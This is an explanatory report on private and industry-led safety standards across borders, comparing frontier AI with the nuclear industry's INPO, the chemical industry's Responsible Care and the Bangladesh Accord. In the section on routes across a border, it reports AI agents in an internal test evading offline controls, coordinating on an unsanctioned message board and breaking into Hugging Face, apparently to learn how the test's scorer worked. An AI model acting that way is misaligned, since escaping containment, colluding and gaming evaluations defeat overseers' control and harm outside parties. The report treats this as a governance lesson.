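# Private and industry-led AI safety standards across national borders

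## What a private safety standard is and how it can work across borders

A private safety standard is a safety rule written by a body other than a legislature, such as a company, an engineers' society, an insurer, a trade union or an international committee. Some of these rules apply in dozens of countries at once. In artificial intelligence (AI), they cover questions such as which dangerous abilities a company should look for in a new model and who should check its findings. The stakes are highest with frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models and sell them to customers across much of the world. A statute applies only within the jurisdiction of the state that enacted it, whereas a private rule has no formal territorial limit. But a private rule also has no police or courts to enforce it, so its force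 has to come from customers, staff, the rest of the industry, or a government that decides to support it.

### Standards, certificates and the bodies behind them

A voluntary standard is a written rule or specification that no law requires anyone to follow. But a customer may write it into a contract, or a legislature may later make it compulsory, and a company that then ignores it loses the order or breaks the law. Most voluntary standards come from standards bodies, which are organisations that write standards by a fixed procedure. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

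A standards body might publish a specification for fire extinguishers that states how large a fire the device must put out and how much pressure the cylinder must withstand. Checking whether a given extinguisher meets the specification is called conformity assessment, a term that ISO's *Conformity assessment* also applies to services, processes, systems and people. The manufacturer can do the checking itself, a buyer such as a hotel chain can test a sample before placing a large order, or an independent laboratory can do it. When an independent body checks the extinguisher and gives a written assurance that it meets the standard, that assurance is a certification. ISO does not certify anything itself, so a company that wants a certificate has to go to an outside certifier. Accreditation is official recognition, from what ISO describes as another independent body, that a certifier is competent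 to certify.

An AI model is harder to check than a fire extinguisher, which a laboratory can test on a real fire. Nobody can try every possible input to a large neural network, and its makers cannot yet fully explain why it produces a given output. Two competent testers may therefore disagree about whether a model is safe, and a safety certificate cannot be more reliable than the tests it is based on.

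A self-regulatory organisation goes further than a standards body. It is a private, industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under a government agency. For example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission, can fine American stockbrokers or expel them from the business. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exploring an AI body on this model, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). A long-standing worry about such bodies is regulatory capture, in which companies control the rule-maker that should govern them.

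### Why companies may want a common rule and still break it

Companies can benefit from binding themselves to a shared safety standard, but they may still need someone to enforce it, even if they all like the rule. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains why. Testing takes time and money. If being first to market is worth a lot, a company that cuts its testing gains ground on its rivals, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. They may all end up in roughly the same position as before, but with riskier products. The paper calls this a collective action problem because the companies would all be better off if none of them cut testing, yet each expects to do better by cutting its own.

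A simple game between two developers, A and B, illustrates the structure. Each has a new model and must decide whether to test it thoroughly before release or rush it out. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B would both rather test and get 3 each than rush and get 1 each, so both would sign a rule that says "test first". But A does better by rushing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B tests, and 1 instead of 0 if B rushes. The same is true for B, so both rush and get 1 each.

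Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely. Four of them change the numbers in this table: a larger shared gain from cooperating (raise the 3), a smaller loss when the other side does not cooperate (raise the 0), a smaller gain from cheating (lower the 4) and a worse outcome when everybody cheats (lower the 1). The fifth is trust. They also concede that the 4 may be wrong. Latecomers to a market can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes, and if that advantage is large enough, there is no incentive to rush and therefore no cooperation problem.

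Suppose the temptation is real, though. Three things could offset it:

- Buyers may pay a premium, *b*, for a model whose developer tested it.
- Staff who object to rushing may resign, or turn down job offers, at a cost *w* to the developer that rushes.
- Somebody (an industry body, a customer with a contract, a regulator) may impose a penalty *p* on a developer that rushes, with probability *q* that the penalty is actually applied.

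If the rival tests, testing now earns 3 + *b* and rushing earns, on average, 4 − *w* − *qp*. If the rival rushes, testing earns *b* and rushing earns 1 − *w* − *qp*. Both comparisons reduce to the same condition. Testing is the better choice, whatever the rival does, when

*b* + *w* + *qp* > 1.

The 1 on the right is a developer's gain from rushing in the original table, which happens to be the same in both columns. With other payoffs, there could be two thresholds, and the higher one would apply.

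Suppose *b* = 0.3, *w* = 0.2, *q* = 0.2 and *p* = 3. The expected penalty is 0.6 and the sum is 1.1, so a developer does better by testing, by 3.3 to 3.2 if its rival tests and by 0.3 to 0.2 if its rival rushes. Without the staff cost, the sum drops to 0.9 and both developers go back to rushing, even though the buyers and the penalty remain. To make up the difference, the chance of a penalty would have to rise from 20 per cent to just over 23, or the penalty itself from 3 to more than 3.5. These figures are illustrative and do not come from any real developer's accounts, but in general weak pressures add up, and a modest one can decide the outcome when the others fall just short.

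*Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a review from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, sorts the known remedies for collective action problems into government regulation, private markets and self-organising by a community. It finds that no single one of these is likely to deal with the full range of cases in AI.

### How strong the pressures are likely to be

Buyers will pay a premium for a safe product only if they can tell it from an unsafe one. Askell and colleagues point out that customers cannot judge the safety of a complex machine learning system for themselves, just as passengers cannot judge aviation software. If customers reward membership of a scheme but cannot tell when a member rushes, a member that rushes also collects the premium, *b*. It is then a free rider, a company that benefits from the good name a standard produces without bearing its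 cost. Because a member collects the premium whether or not it rushes, the premium cancels out of the comparison, and the remaining terms in the worked example come to only 0.8. The economic case for certification is that a reliable certificate lets buyers pay the premium to the developers that earned it.

Even buyers who can see how safe a product is may not pay enough for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies suffer the embarrassment, so they want a safer model, and competition generally drives them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. But the provider, whose position is like that of a frontier developer,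 may spend too little because it bargains with each agency over the access fee and captures only part of the value its safety work creates. The analysis covers only lower-impact errors, not the catastrophic risks that worry people most about frontier models, for which *b* could be smaller still.

Askell and her co-authors treat companies as pure profit-seekers for most of their argument, but say they do not believe this, because people run and staff these companies, and technology employees had already shown by 2019 that they cared what their products did. How much this concern costs an employer is an empirical question.

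Formal models have included penalties since at least 2020, when *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* added sanctions and rewards to a repeated race in which taking safety precautions lowers a developer's payoff. The weak point in practice is detection. A large fine has little effect if almost nobody incurs it, and detecting violations requires access to what a company does before release, which outsiders seldom have.

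### What the small game leaves out

Its largest omission is harm to people who neither build the AI model nor buy it, since neither the four payoffs nor the condition includes them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, gives the example of AI tools that produce intimate images of people without their consent, where the price of the product doesn't reflect the harm to victims. A rule can therefore satisfy the condition and hold among the companies while requiring far less testing than the public would want. Agreement among rivals is also not good in itself. Companies that undercut each other on price face a collective action problem too, but their customers benefit from it, which is one reason agreements among rivals face close scrutiny under competition law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate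 AI Safety Risks*, argues that the prospect of this scrutiny may deter even useful cooperation on safety.

The premise that companies want the rule is also an assumption. In the race model that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) borrows from earlier work, each company earns 1.0 in a round when both play safe and 2.0 when both play unsafe. If they considered only one round, neither would sign a safety agreement. The deterrent in the model is a private risk that grows with unsafe choices and can wipe out everything a company has earned in the race, including the prize.

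The game also has only one round, whereas real developers release model after model, which makes testing easier to sustain. Suppose each developer tests until it sees the other rush, and then never tests again. Rushing yields 4 once and 1 in every later round, while testing yields 3 every time. If δ is the weight a developer gives to the next round relative to the present one, testing is at least as good as rushing when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/3. This is a modest requirement and needs no premium or penalty, but each side must notice promptly when the other rushes. If a developer can rush for two rounds before the other reacts, the required weight rises from 0.33 to about 0.58.

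In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a much richer version. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a standstill) to 1 (full speed). Knowledge of how to keep AI safe advances at a steady rate *g*, which is less than 1. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what this knowledge can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium (a state in which neither firm gains by changing course alone) and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, and the firms could settle into either.

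If a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, two equally capable firms each give up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β) by slowing to the safe pace. At the edge of safety, both do better by keeping to that pace than by racing forever when the effective disaster rate exceeds this amount. With α − β at 10 per cent a year and *g* at one half, again purely for illustration, both would do better by holding back if the disaster risk were above 5 per cent a year.

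A private standard looks most useful in the middle range, because firms there need some reason to expect restraint from each other, and a published rule with checks could supply it. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. When a firm's internal capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, a longer delay lets it build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Repetition also may not help for long. Askell and her co-authors note that very rapid progress would make the contest more like a single round, because a company that falls behind may never get the chance to retaliate.

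### Routes across a border

A private rule can reach companies and users in another country in at least five ways.

- A company can follow one practice everywhere, as when a developer tests a model once under its own safety framework (its published policy on dangerous capabilities) and releases the same model worldwide.
- A buyer can write a standard into its contracts and require its suppliers to write it into theirs, which carries the rule down the supply chain to firms abroad.
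- Certifiers, accreditation bodies or governments in different countries can agree to recognise each other's results, so that a certificate from one country counts in another.
- The authorities or the main buyers in a large market can make a standard a condition of selling there, and foreign companies that want the business then have to meet it.
- States can adopt a private standard as their own, and members of the World Trade Organization already have a general duty to base technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist.

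In AI, a single frontier developer's practices are unusually powerful because thousands of products can depend on one model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for independent audits of the leading developers, notes that a safety improvement by one of them benefits many applications built on its models. It adds that an audit of a company that builds on another developer's model is fully credible only if someone has audited that model too.

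Problems arise when none of these routes reaches a rival. In the worked example, if developer B is in a country where nobody can impose the penalty, the sum for B is only 0.5, so B rushes. A still does slightly better by testing (0.3) than by rushing (0.2), but it would have had 3.3 if B had also tested. A company in A's position therefore has good reason to want the rule extended abroad or, failing that, to want it relaxed at home or to move. National laws face the same difficulty. Askell and colleagues warned that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, and that states might compete to offer them lighter regulation.

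Private AI safety standards were a fairly specialised subject until July 2026, when OpenAI agents in an internal test of hacking skills got around the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mostly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot" and attributed it primarily to a research model for internal use only. A rule about testing before release would not have covered that model. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that by the end of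 the month Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had called for an international standards body for new models, and the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft had endorsed the idea.

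## Nuclear operators and chemical makers: two industries that policed themselves

American nuclear utilities and chemical makers each built a private safety regime after a disaster. Their reasons were similar, since the public tended to blame the whole industry for whatever its worst member did. The nuclear regime had the backing of a federal regulator that could close a plant. The chemical regime had no outside inspectors for its first decade and never expelled a member.

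### How INPO evaluates a plant

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly under the influence of the presidential commission on the accident. Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it since. INPO now has 22 members, about 375 staff (some on loan from the utilities) and a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues. These figures come from INPO's own account of itself in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

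INPO visits each plant about every two years, alternating a full review with a smaller visit. A full review takes 18 to 25 people, including staff from other companies' plants. They watch maintenance work and control-room crews handling simulated emergencies, and compare what they see with written criteria that go beyond federal rules. INPO then gives the plant an overall score from 1 (the best) to 5. The utility's chief executive hears the results in person at an exit meeting. The team may also share hunches there that fall short of findings, so that managers can act before the plant's performance suffers.

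INPO's evaluation results are confidential, but members have authorised it to send their reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the utilities' collective insurer. A poor evaluation can raise a utility's premiums.

When a utility doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive speaks to the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its directors. INPO has also had utilities appear before its own board, which consists almost entirely of chief executives from member companies. The executives judging a badly run utility therefore have plants of their own that would suffer if it had an accident. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership.

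The NRC is mostly not involved in this. Its inspectors check compliance with federal rules, while INPO judges plants against a higher and rather vaguer standard of excellence. But if INPO learns of a violation that the utility should have reported and hasn't, it must make sure the NRC finds out.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's dealings with Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, are unusually well documented. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, described them in a confidential letter to a director of the plant's operator, the Philadelphia Electric Company. The company's president, Austin (1988), then forwarded the letter to the NRC.

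In December 1984, INPO's evaluators found performance slipping and told the chief executive they were worried about supervision, standards and accountability. They came back early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards there were "unacceptably low", and managers were so defensive at the exit meeting that INPO followed up with a special letter. The next evaluation, in October 1986, found some improvement and gave the plant a 4. By then, NRC staff had criticised the same defensiveness in their own report, and in November the agency's chairman met the chief executive privately.

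None of this fixed the problem. In late 1986, the company hired six General Electric engineers to work alongside the shifts and make the operators more professional. The operators resented the engineers, who complained to management, got nowhere and went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987, the agency ordered both reactors to shut down. Stello (1988) told the commissioners in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* that, before the order, investigators had confirmed reports of operators sleeping and leaving the control room unattended.

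INPO spent the rest of the year trying to find out what had happened. In September it returned the plant's rating to 5. The company at first refused to let INPO see its internal investigation, but an INPO manager read the seven-inch-thick file in December. The interviews described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everybody in the control room was asleep.

In his letter, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", but he held head office responsible, where nobody appeared to have faced consequences. INPO asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's chairman. Austin forwarded the letter on 29 January, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019).

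The NRC proposed fining the company $1.25 million and 33 operators $500 to $1,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. The reactors stayed shut until the commissioners voted in April 1989 to allow a restart. By then the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million in plant modifications, replacement power and its share of the fine, the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported. The fine was the largest in the agency's history, but it was at most 0.5% of that amount. INPO had no power to order a shutdown, which hurt the company far more than the fine did.

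In the two-developer game of the previous section, a rule holds if the chance of detection, *q*, times the penalty, *p*, is large enough. At Peach Bottom, INPO had a fairly high *q* but a low *p*. INPO knew the plant was in trouble more than two years before the shutdown, but four visits, several letters and a private meeting did not change the management. Its detection also had gaps, since Pate's chronology of the visits before the shutdown does not mention sleeping operators, and that information came from contractors who were in the room every night.

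### Has INPO made reactors safer?

It is hard to establish how much INPO has improved safety, despite its good reputation. By INPO's own figures, the median American plant is available to produce more than 93 per cent of its potential output, and workers' collective radiation dose is near an all-time low. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's trade body, NEI, credits the improvement to the utilities and the NRC as well as INPO. Because every operator joined INPO, there are no non-members to compare them with.

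Confidentiality makes INPO's results even harder to judge. In an account dated January 2025, INPO said its ten-year goal of halving the number of "consequential events" (mishaps that could lead to something worse) was "proving to be challenging". A year later, INPO executive Jeff Place said in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) that the industry had beaten its annual target every year. Both statements may be true, but outsiders have no plant ratings to check them against.

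INPO defends this secrecy by arguing, probably correctly, that staff speak frankly to evaluators only if they trust them to keep the information private.

### WANO: the same inspections across borders

After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, operators around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), about ten years after INPO was founded. WANO uses the same kind of peer review as INPO, and the two bodies have jointly published the criteria. WANO works through regional centres, and INPO runs the one in Atlanta, which covers all US utilities as well as operators in Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and China. INPO's staff visit the gas-cooled reactors at Shidao Bay in China several times a year. Place told Gallier that INPO does exactly the same work at Koeberg in South Africa as at Byron in Illinois.

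INPO works abroad largely out of self-interest. Place described this work as a way to "de-risk" poor performance abroad that could hurt the plants in INPO's own region.

WANO's weakness is enforcement. INPO's policy of increasing pressure on a failing plant binds its American members, but foreign utilities in WANO's Atlanta region follow it voluntarily. There is also no worldwide equivalent of the NRC. Each operator answers to its own national regulator, so the force behind a bad review depends on the country. US export controls have also reduced the technical information INPO can share with WANO in recent years, according to INPO's account in the NRC report.

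Politics has also affected WANO. Several utilities moved from its Moscow centre to its Paris centre because of the war between Russia and Ukraine, and WANO is now setting up another centre in Shanghai. The utilities stayed in the association, so the private arrangement survived a war that might have ended it. But if operators can change centres, one could in principle seek more lenient inspectors, though nothing suggests that these utilities did.

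### Responsible Care

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans' opinion of the chemical industry was already falling, and the share with a favourable view went from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members (about 180 firms by the late 1990s) had to adopt. It had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them.

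The codes set out the procedures a company should have but let the company decide what results to aim for. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in the office. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the form. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

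These details come from *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox's 2000 study of whether the programme worked. They had an advantage over anyone who has studied INPO, because most chemical firms never joined the programme and federal law made plants above a certain size report their toxic emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Membership grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and members owned roughly a third of the plants.

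King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Because big plants emit more than small ones, they also estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each year and each branch of the industry. A plant's score was the gap between that estimate and its actual emissions. They averaged the scores of each firm's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and then tested whether members' scores improved faster from year to year than those of non-members.

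Chemical makers that joined the program improved more slowly than those that didn't. Members had started out dirtier than comparable firms, and would have been expected to improve faster, since dirty firms generally did. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than they had before, while members continued at about the same rate.

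The evidence that membership did harm is not strong. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test had little data, because it relied on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, and so looked dirtier at the start than they were. It is safer to conclude that the programme showed no sign of speeding up its members' progress.

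King and Lenox attribute this to opportunism. A dirty firm could join to hide among cleaner ones, and a member could adopt the codes on paper but skip the expensive parts. Either would free ride on the programme's reputation. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) had already identified similar collective action problems in Australia, where the industry ran its own version of Responsible Care, and argued that regulating the industry's pollution would take more than self-regulation.

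### Later studies, before and after certification

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, returned to the question with data on 3,278 plants up to 2001. Because firms choose whether to join, members may pollute more or less than other firms for reasons unrelated to the programme. To account for this, they used factors that help predict participation but should not themselves affect a plant's pollution, such as whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so this increase is equivalent to losing nearly four years of progress.

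The same two economists got a quite different result for accidents. The main estimate in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) is that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69 per cent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100. Both estimates cover the years before the programme had any outside certification.

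A plausible reason the programme cut accidents but raised pollution is that companies already want to prevent explosions, which wreck their own plants and make the news, and can use their competitors' advice on how to do it. Routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If that is right, advice and peer pressure are enough where failure harms the company itself, but much weaker where it harms somebody else.

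The trade association redesigned the programme in 2002. According to Quality Digest, some members objected to the cost during a downturn and nobody was keen on another audit, but a majority backed a new management system with independent certification. Certification became compulsory in 2005. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report according to which his work with Lenox directly helped improve the programme.

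It is not clear that this helped. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found no statistically significant average effect on the probability or severity of accidents. This does not prove that the effect was zero, and if membership had already prevented most of the avoidable accidents, certifiers had less room to improve safety. Still, the result counts somewhat against the view that outside certification was what self-regulation lacked. Certifying a management system confirms that a company has the system, but it does not show that the company's plants are safer.

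### Whether self-regulation needs sanctions

King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation probably needs explicit penalties, and that "informed outsiders" should administer them. A trade association is badly placed to do this, partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors may punish one another. The outsiders could be regulators, independent certifiers, or even journalists and campaigners with access to good data. King and Lenox borrow the phrase "regulatory gorilla in the closet" from Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied INPO closely and used it to describe the NRC.

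Peach Bottom mostly supports King and Lenox, though the NRC did not wait for INPO to share its findings. They write that INPO has twice chosen to show its assessments to the NRC, and that in one case a shutdown followed. At Peach Bottom, the NRC acted on the contractors' information, and INPO asked the company to pass on its letter nine months after the reactors had stopped.

Other scholars think that shame, shared norms and the copying of good practice can discipline companies without formal penalties. The accident figures for Responsible Care are good evidence for this view, at least for harms that companies already want to avoid. The evidence on pollution goes against it, and that evidence exists only because the law forced companies to publish their emissions. King and Lenox note that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

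### How far the comparison with AI holds

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw eight lessons for AI from schemes like these, four from aviation and four from nuclear power. They conclude that voluntary safety initiatives can play an important part in governing frontier AI because such initiatives use developers' expertise and resources. Five of their seven recommendations are for industry consortia and two are for national regulators, so they evidently do not expect companies to manage alone.

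Frontier AI developers most resemble nuclear operators in being few. INPO has 22 members, more than there are frontier developers, and can send its president to see any chief executive who is causing trouble. That would be much harder among the chemical industry's hundreds of firms. But even INPO has trouble with newcomers. Place told Gallier that INPO has had little contact with some start-ups designing very small reactors, and that it has to negotiate non-disclosure agreements before developers will talk, because they want to protect their designs. AI developers guard their methods at least as closely, and they compete far more directly than utilities did in 1979, when regulated markets gave a utility little to gain from another's disgrace.

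That rivalry also weakens the case that AI developers share a fate. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the heads of several companies backed an international standards body within weeks, much as the utilities had rallied after Three Mile Island. But customers can switch AI developers in an afternoon, so an accident at one company might bring its competitors business as well as suspicion. A shared fate is also not enough by itself. The chemical makers had one, since polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish between companies. Members of their trade association still cut pollution no faster than non-members.

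The largest difference between nuclear power and frontier AI is the state's role. The NRC had power over Philadelphia Electric because the company needed an operating licence, and no US statute requires frontier AI developers to hold a comparable one. Without something similar, an AI version of INPO could send letters and hold exit meetings, but a company determined to ignore them could do so for longer than Philadelphia Electric did at Peach Bottom.

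Nuclear power was also a fairly mature technology when INPO was founded. INPO's evaluators can compare a plant with dozens of similar ones and with more than 40 years of records, whereas AI researchers still disagree about how to test whether a model is safe. This difference matters less than it might seem, because very little of what went wrong at Peach Bottom had to do with reactor physics. The evaluators complained about supervisors who failed to oversee their staff and managers who didn't want to hear bad news. An inspector could look for the same problems at an AI company today, for instance by asking who reads the monitoring alerts overnight and what happened to the last employee who reported a problem.

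## The Bangladesh Accord: a factory safety standard agreed by unions and brands

The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh was a 2013 contract between trade unions and clothing brands. Unions and companies had equal numbers of seats on its governing committee, whereas companies ran INPO and Responsible Care for themselves. Either side could take the other to arbitration. The Accord is probably the clearest case of workers and buyers together making a private safety standard enforceable across borders.

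### Rana Plaza

On 23 April 2013, large cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed a bank, shops and several garment factories. The bank and shops stayed shut the next day, but several thousand garment workers went in, although some had raised the alarm. The building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017) points out that auditors had checked two of its factories shortly before. The codes of conduct that brands imposed on their suppliers mostly dealt with working conditions and paid little attention to structural safety.

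In 2012, two campaign groups and several Bangladeshi unions had already drafted a binding alternative, a memorandum committing brands to invest in building safety. It needed four companies to take effect, but fewer signed. Within weeks of the collapse, about 40 brands signed its successor, the Accord, and the number had grown to 220 by July 2015, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. The other parties were eight Bangladeshi unions and two global federations, IndustriALL for garment workers and UNI for shop workers. The factory owners, who employed the garment workers, were not parties.

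### From a locked gate to a lost customer

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) placed factory inspectors under a chief safety inspector who was independent of the brands, the unions and the factories. The inspectors looked for hazards such as lockable gates across fire exits. The Accord's steering committee appointed the chief inspector but could not interfere with inspections or the publication of reports unless there was clear evidence of incompetence or malfeasance. Inspectors had to report within two weeks to the factory's managers, its safety committee, any union there and the brands. The chief inspector had to publish the report, along with any repair plan, within six weeks.

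The brands that bought from the factory then had to make it remove the gate by a fixed deadline. If it refused, they had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it. Many factories supplied several Accord brands, so an owner who refused could lose several customers at once. INPO had no comparable penalty at Peach Bottom. Joint demands also helped owners who were willing to comply, since manufacturers respond best when buyers align their priorities and share the costs, according to a University of Sussex policy brief (2025).

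The contract required brands to bear some of the cost of making factories safer. They paid for the inspections in proportion to how much they bought, up to $500,000 a year each. They also had to agree on prices or other help, such as loans, that let factories afford the repairs. For the first two years, they had to keep up their orders from their main suppliers as long as this was commercially viable. Without that promise, a brand could have moved its orders to another country when its suppliers faced repair bills.

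Workers could refuse, without losing pay, to enter a building they had good reason to think unsafe, and could complain to the inspector in confidence. Donaghey and Reinecke describe two early tests of these protections. At the Dress and Dismatic factory in Dhaka, managers resisted letting workers' representatives join an inspection in 2014. Six months later, union members used the inspection report to show that the building was carrying too much weight. Managers forced nine workers to resign. After a six-month investigation, the Accord ordered the factory to reinstate them with back pay or lose its Accord customers. The factory complied in December 2015.

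The other test was at BEO Apparel, which had about 1,000 workers and supplied the German discounter Lidl. Managers sacked 48 workers who had attended a meeting called by the Accord, and refused to reinstate them. In February 2015, Accord negotiators saw attackers beat a union official and other employees with sticks and iron bars, and had to call the police to get out. The owner closed the factory 15 days later, along with another he owned, because Accord brands could no longer buy from either. The penalty for the owner's conduct also harmed the workers it was meant to protect, who received severance pay but lost their jobs.

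### Arbitration

The steering committee had three company seats, three union seats and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. It had 21 days to decide a dispute by majority vote. The losing side could then take the case to private arbitrators, whose award was binding. Courts in the brand's home country could enforce the award under the New York Convention, a treaty on foreign arbitral awards. A union could therefore hold a European retailer to its promises about a factory in Dhaka without the help of a Bangladeshi court.

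IndustriALL and UNI brought arbitration cases against two brands under the clause in 2016. The cases concerned whether the brands had made suppliers carry out repairs on time and had agreed terms that let the suppliers afford the work, according to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) gives the chronology. Three arbitrators took up the cases in February 2017. In September, they ruled that the claims could go ahead but ordered the parties to keep the brands' names confidential. They planned a hearing in The Hague for March 2018, but one brand settled in December 2017 and the other in January 2018.

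The second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 into a fund the unions had set up to support supply-chain workers, as IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* reported. The two settlements together covered more than 200 factories, according to the law firm LALIVE's *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh* (2018). The tribunal closed both cases in July 2018, after the brands did what they had promised.

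The clause clearly worked as a threat. But because both brands settled, no tribunal decided how much a brand must do to make repairs affordable, the vaguest of its duties. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* acknowledged that a large law firm represented the unions for free. A union without such help might not have been able to bring the claims. Secrecy also spared the two brands embarrassment with their customers.

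### The Alliance

Eastern Eye's *Retailers, unions agree to extend Bangladesh workers safety accord by 3 months* reported that several big North American retailers, including Walmart, Target and Macy's, would not sign a deal that could lead to lawsuits at home. In July 2013, a group led by Walmart and Gap set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Donaghey and Reinecke compared the Accord and the Alliance using 69 interviews and visits to four factories.

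| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Over 200 brands and ten unions | 29 brands, all but one North American |
| Governing body | Equal company and union seats, with an ILO chair | Four brand representatives, three outside experts and an independent chair |
| Brands' legally binding duties | Fees, maintaining orders for two years, enforcing repairs, arbitration | Fees |
| When a worker may refuse to work | Reasonable belief that the building is unsafe | Imminent and serious danger to the worker's life |
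| Factory that punishes complainants | Loses every Accord brand | Each brand decides for itself |
| Factories cut off by September 2016 | 41 | 97 |

The last row is evidence that companies can act without a binding contract. The Alliance had inspected fewer than half as many factories as the Accord but suspended more than twice as many. It also helped workers faster when a factory closed, paying them up to two months' wages from its own fund, often within days. The Accord insisted that employers pay and that workers negotiate with them. Of eight factories that closed under the Accord, one had paid full benefits by the time of the study, three had paid less than the law required, and four cases were still open.

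But Donaghey and Reinecke argue that the Alliance would have been weaker on its own. Many factories supplied brands in both schemes, so the two schemes agreed on common standards based on the national building code and accepted each other's inspections. American students protested that the Alliance gave workers no representation. The Alliance set up a labour committee with advisory powers and, nine months after its launch, added protection against reprisals at the committee's request.

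When the Alliance closed in 2018, it claimed that its factories had completed 93 per cent of repairs, according to Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report*. Fibre2Fashion's *93% remediation in Alliance-affiliated factories complete* reported that 428 factories had finished every major item in their initial plans. Late in its first term, the Accord said that 81 per cent of the hazards found in initial inspections had been fixed and that only 107 factories had finished all repairs, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh*. The dates and factories differ, and the Alliance's average was probably higher because so many slow factories had been suspended. Still, these figures give no sign that the Accord's binding contract sped up repairs.

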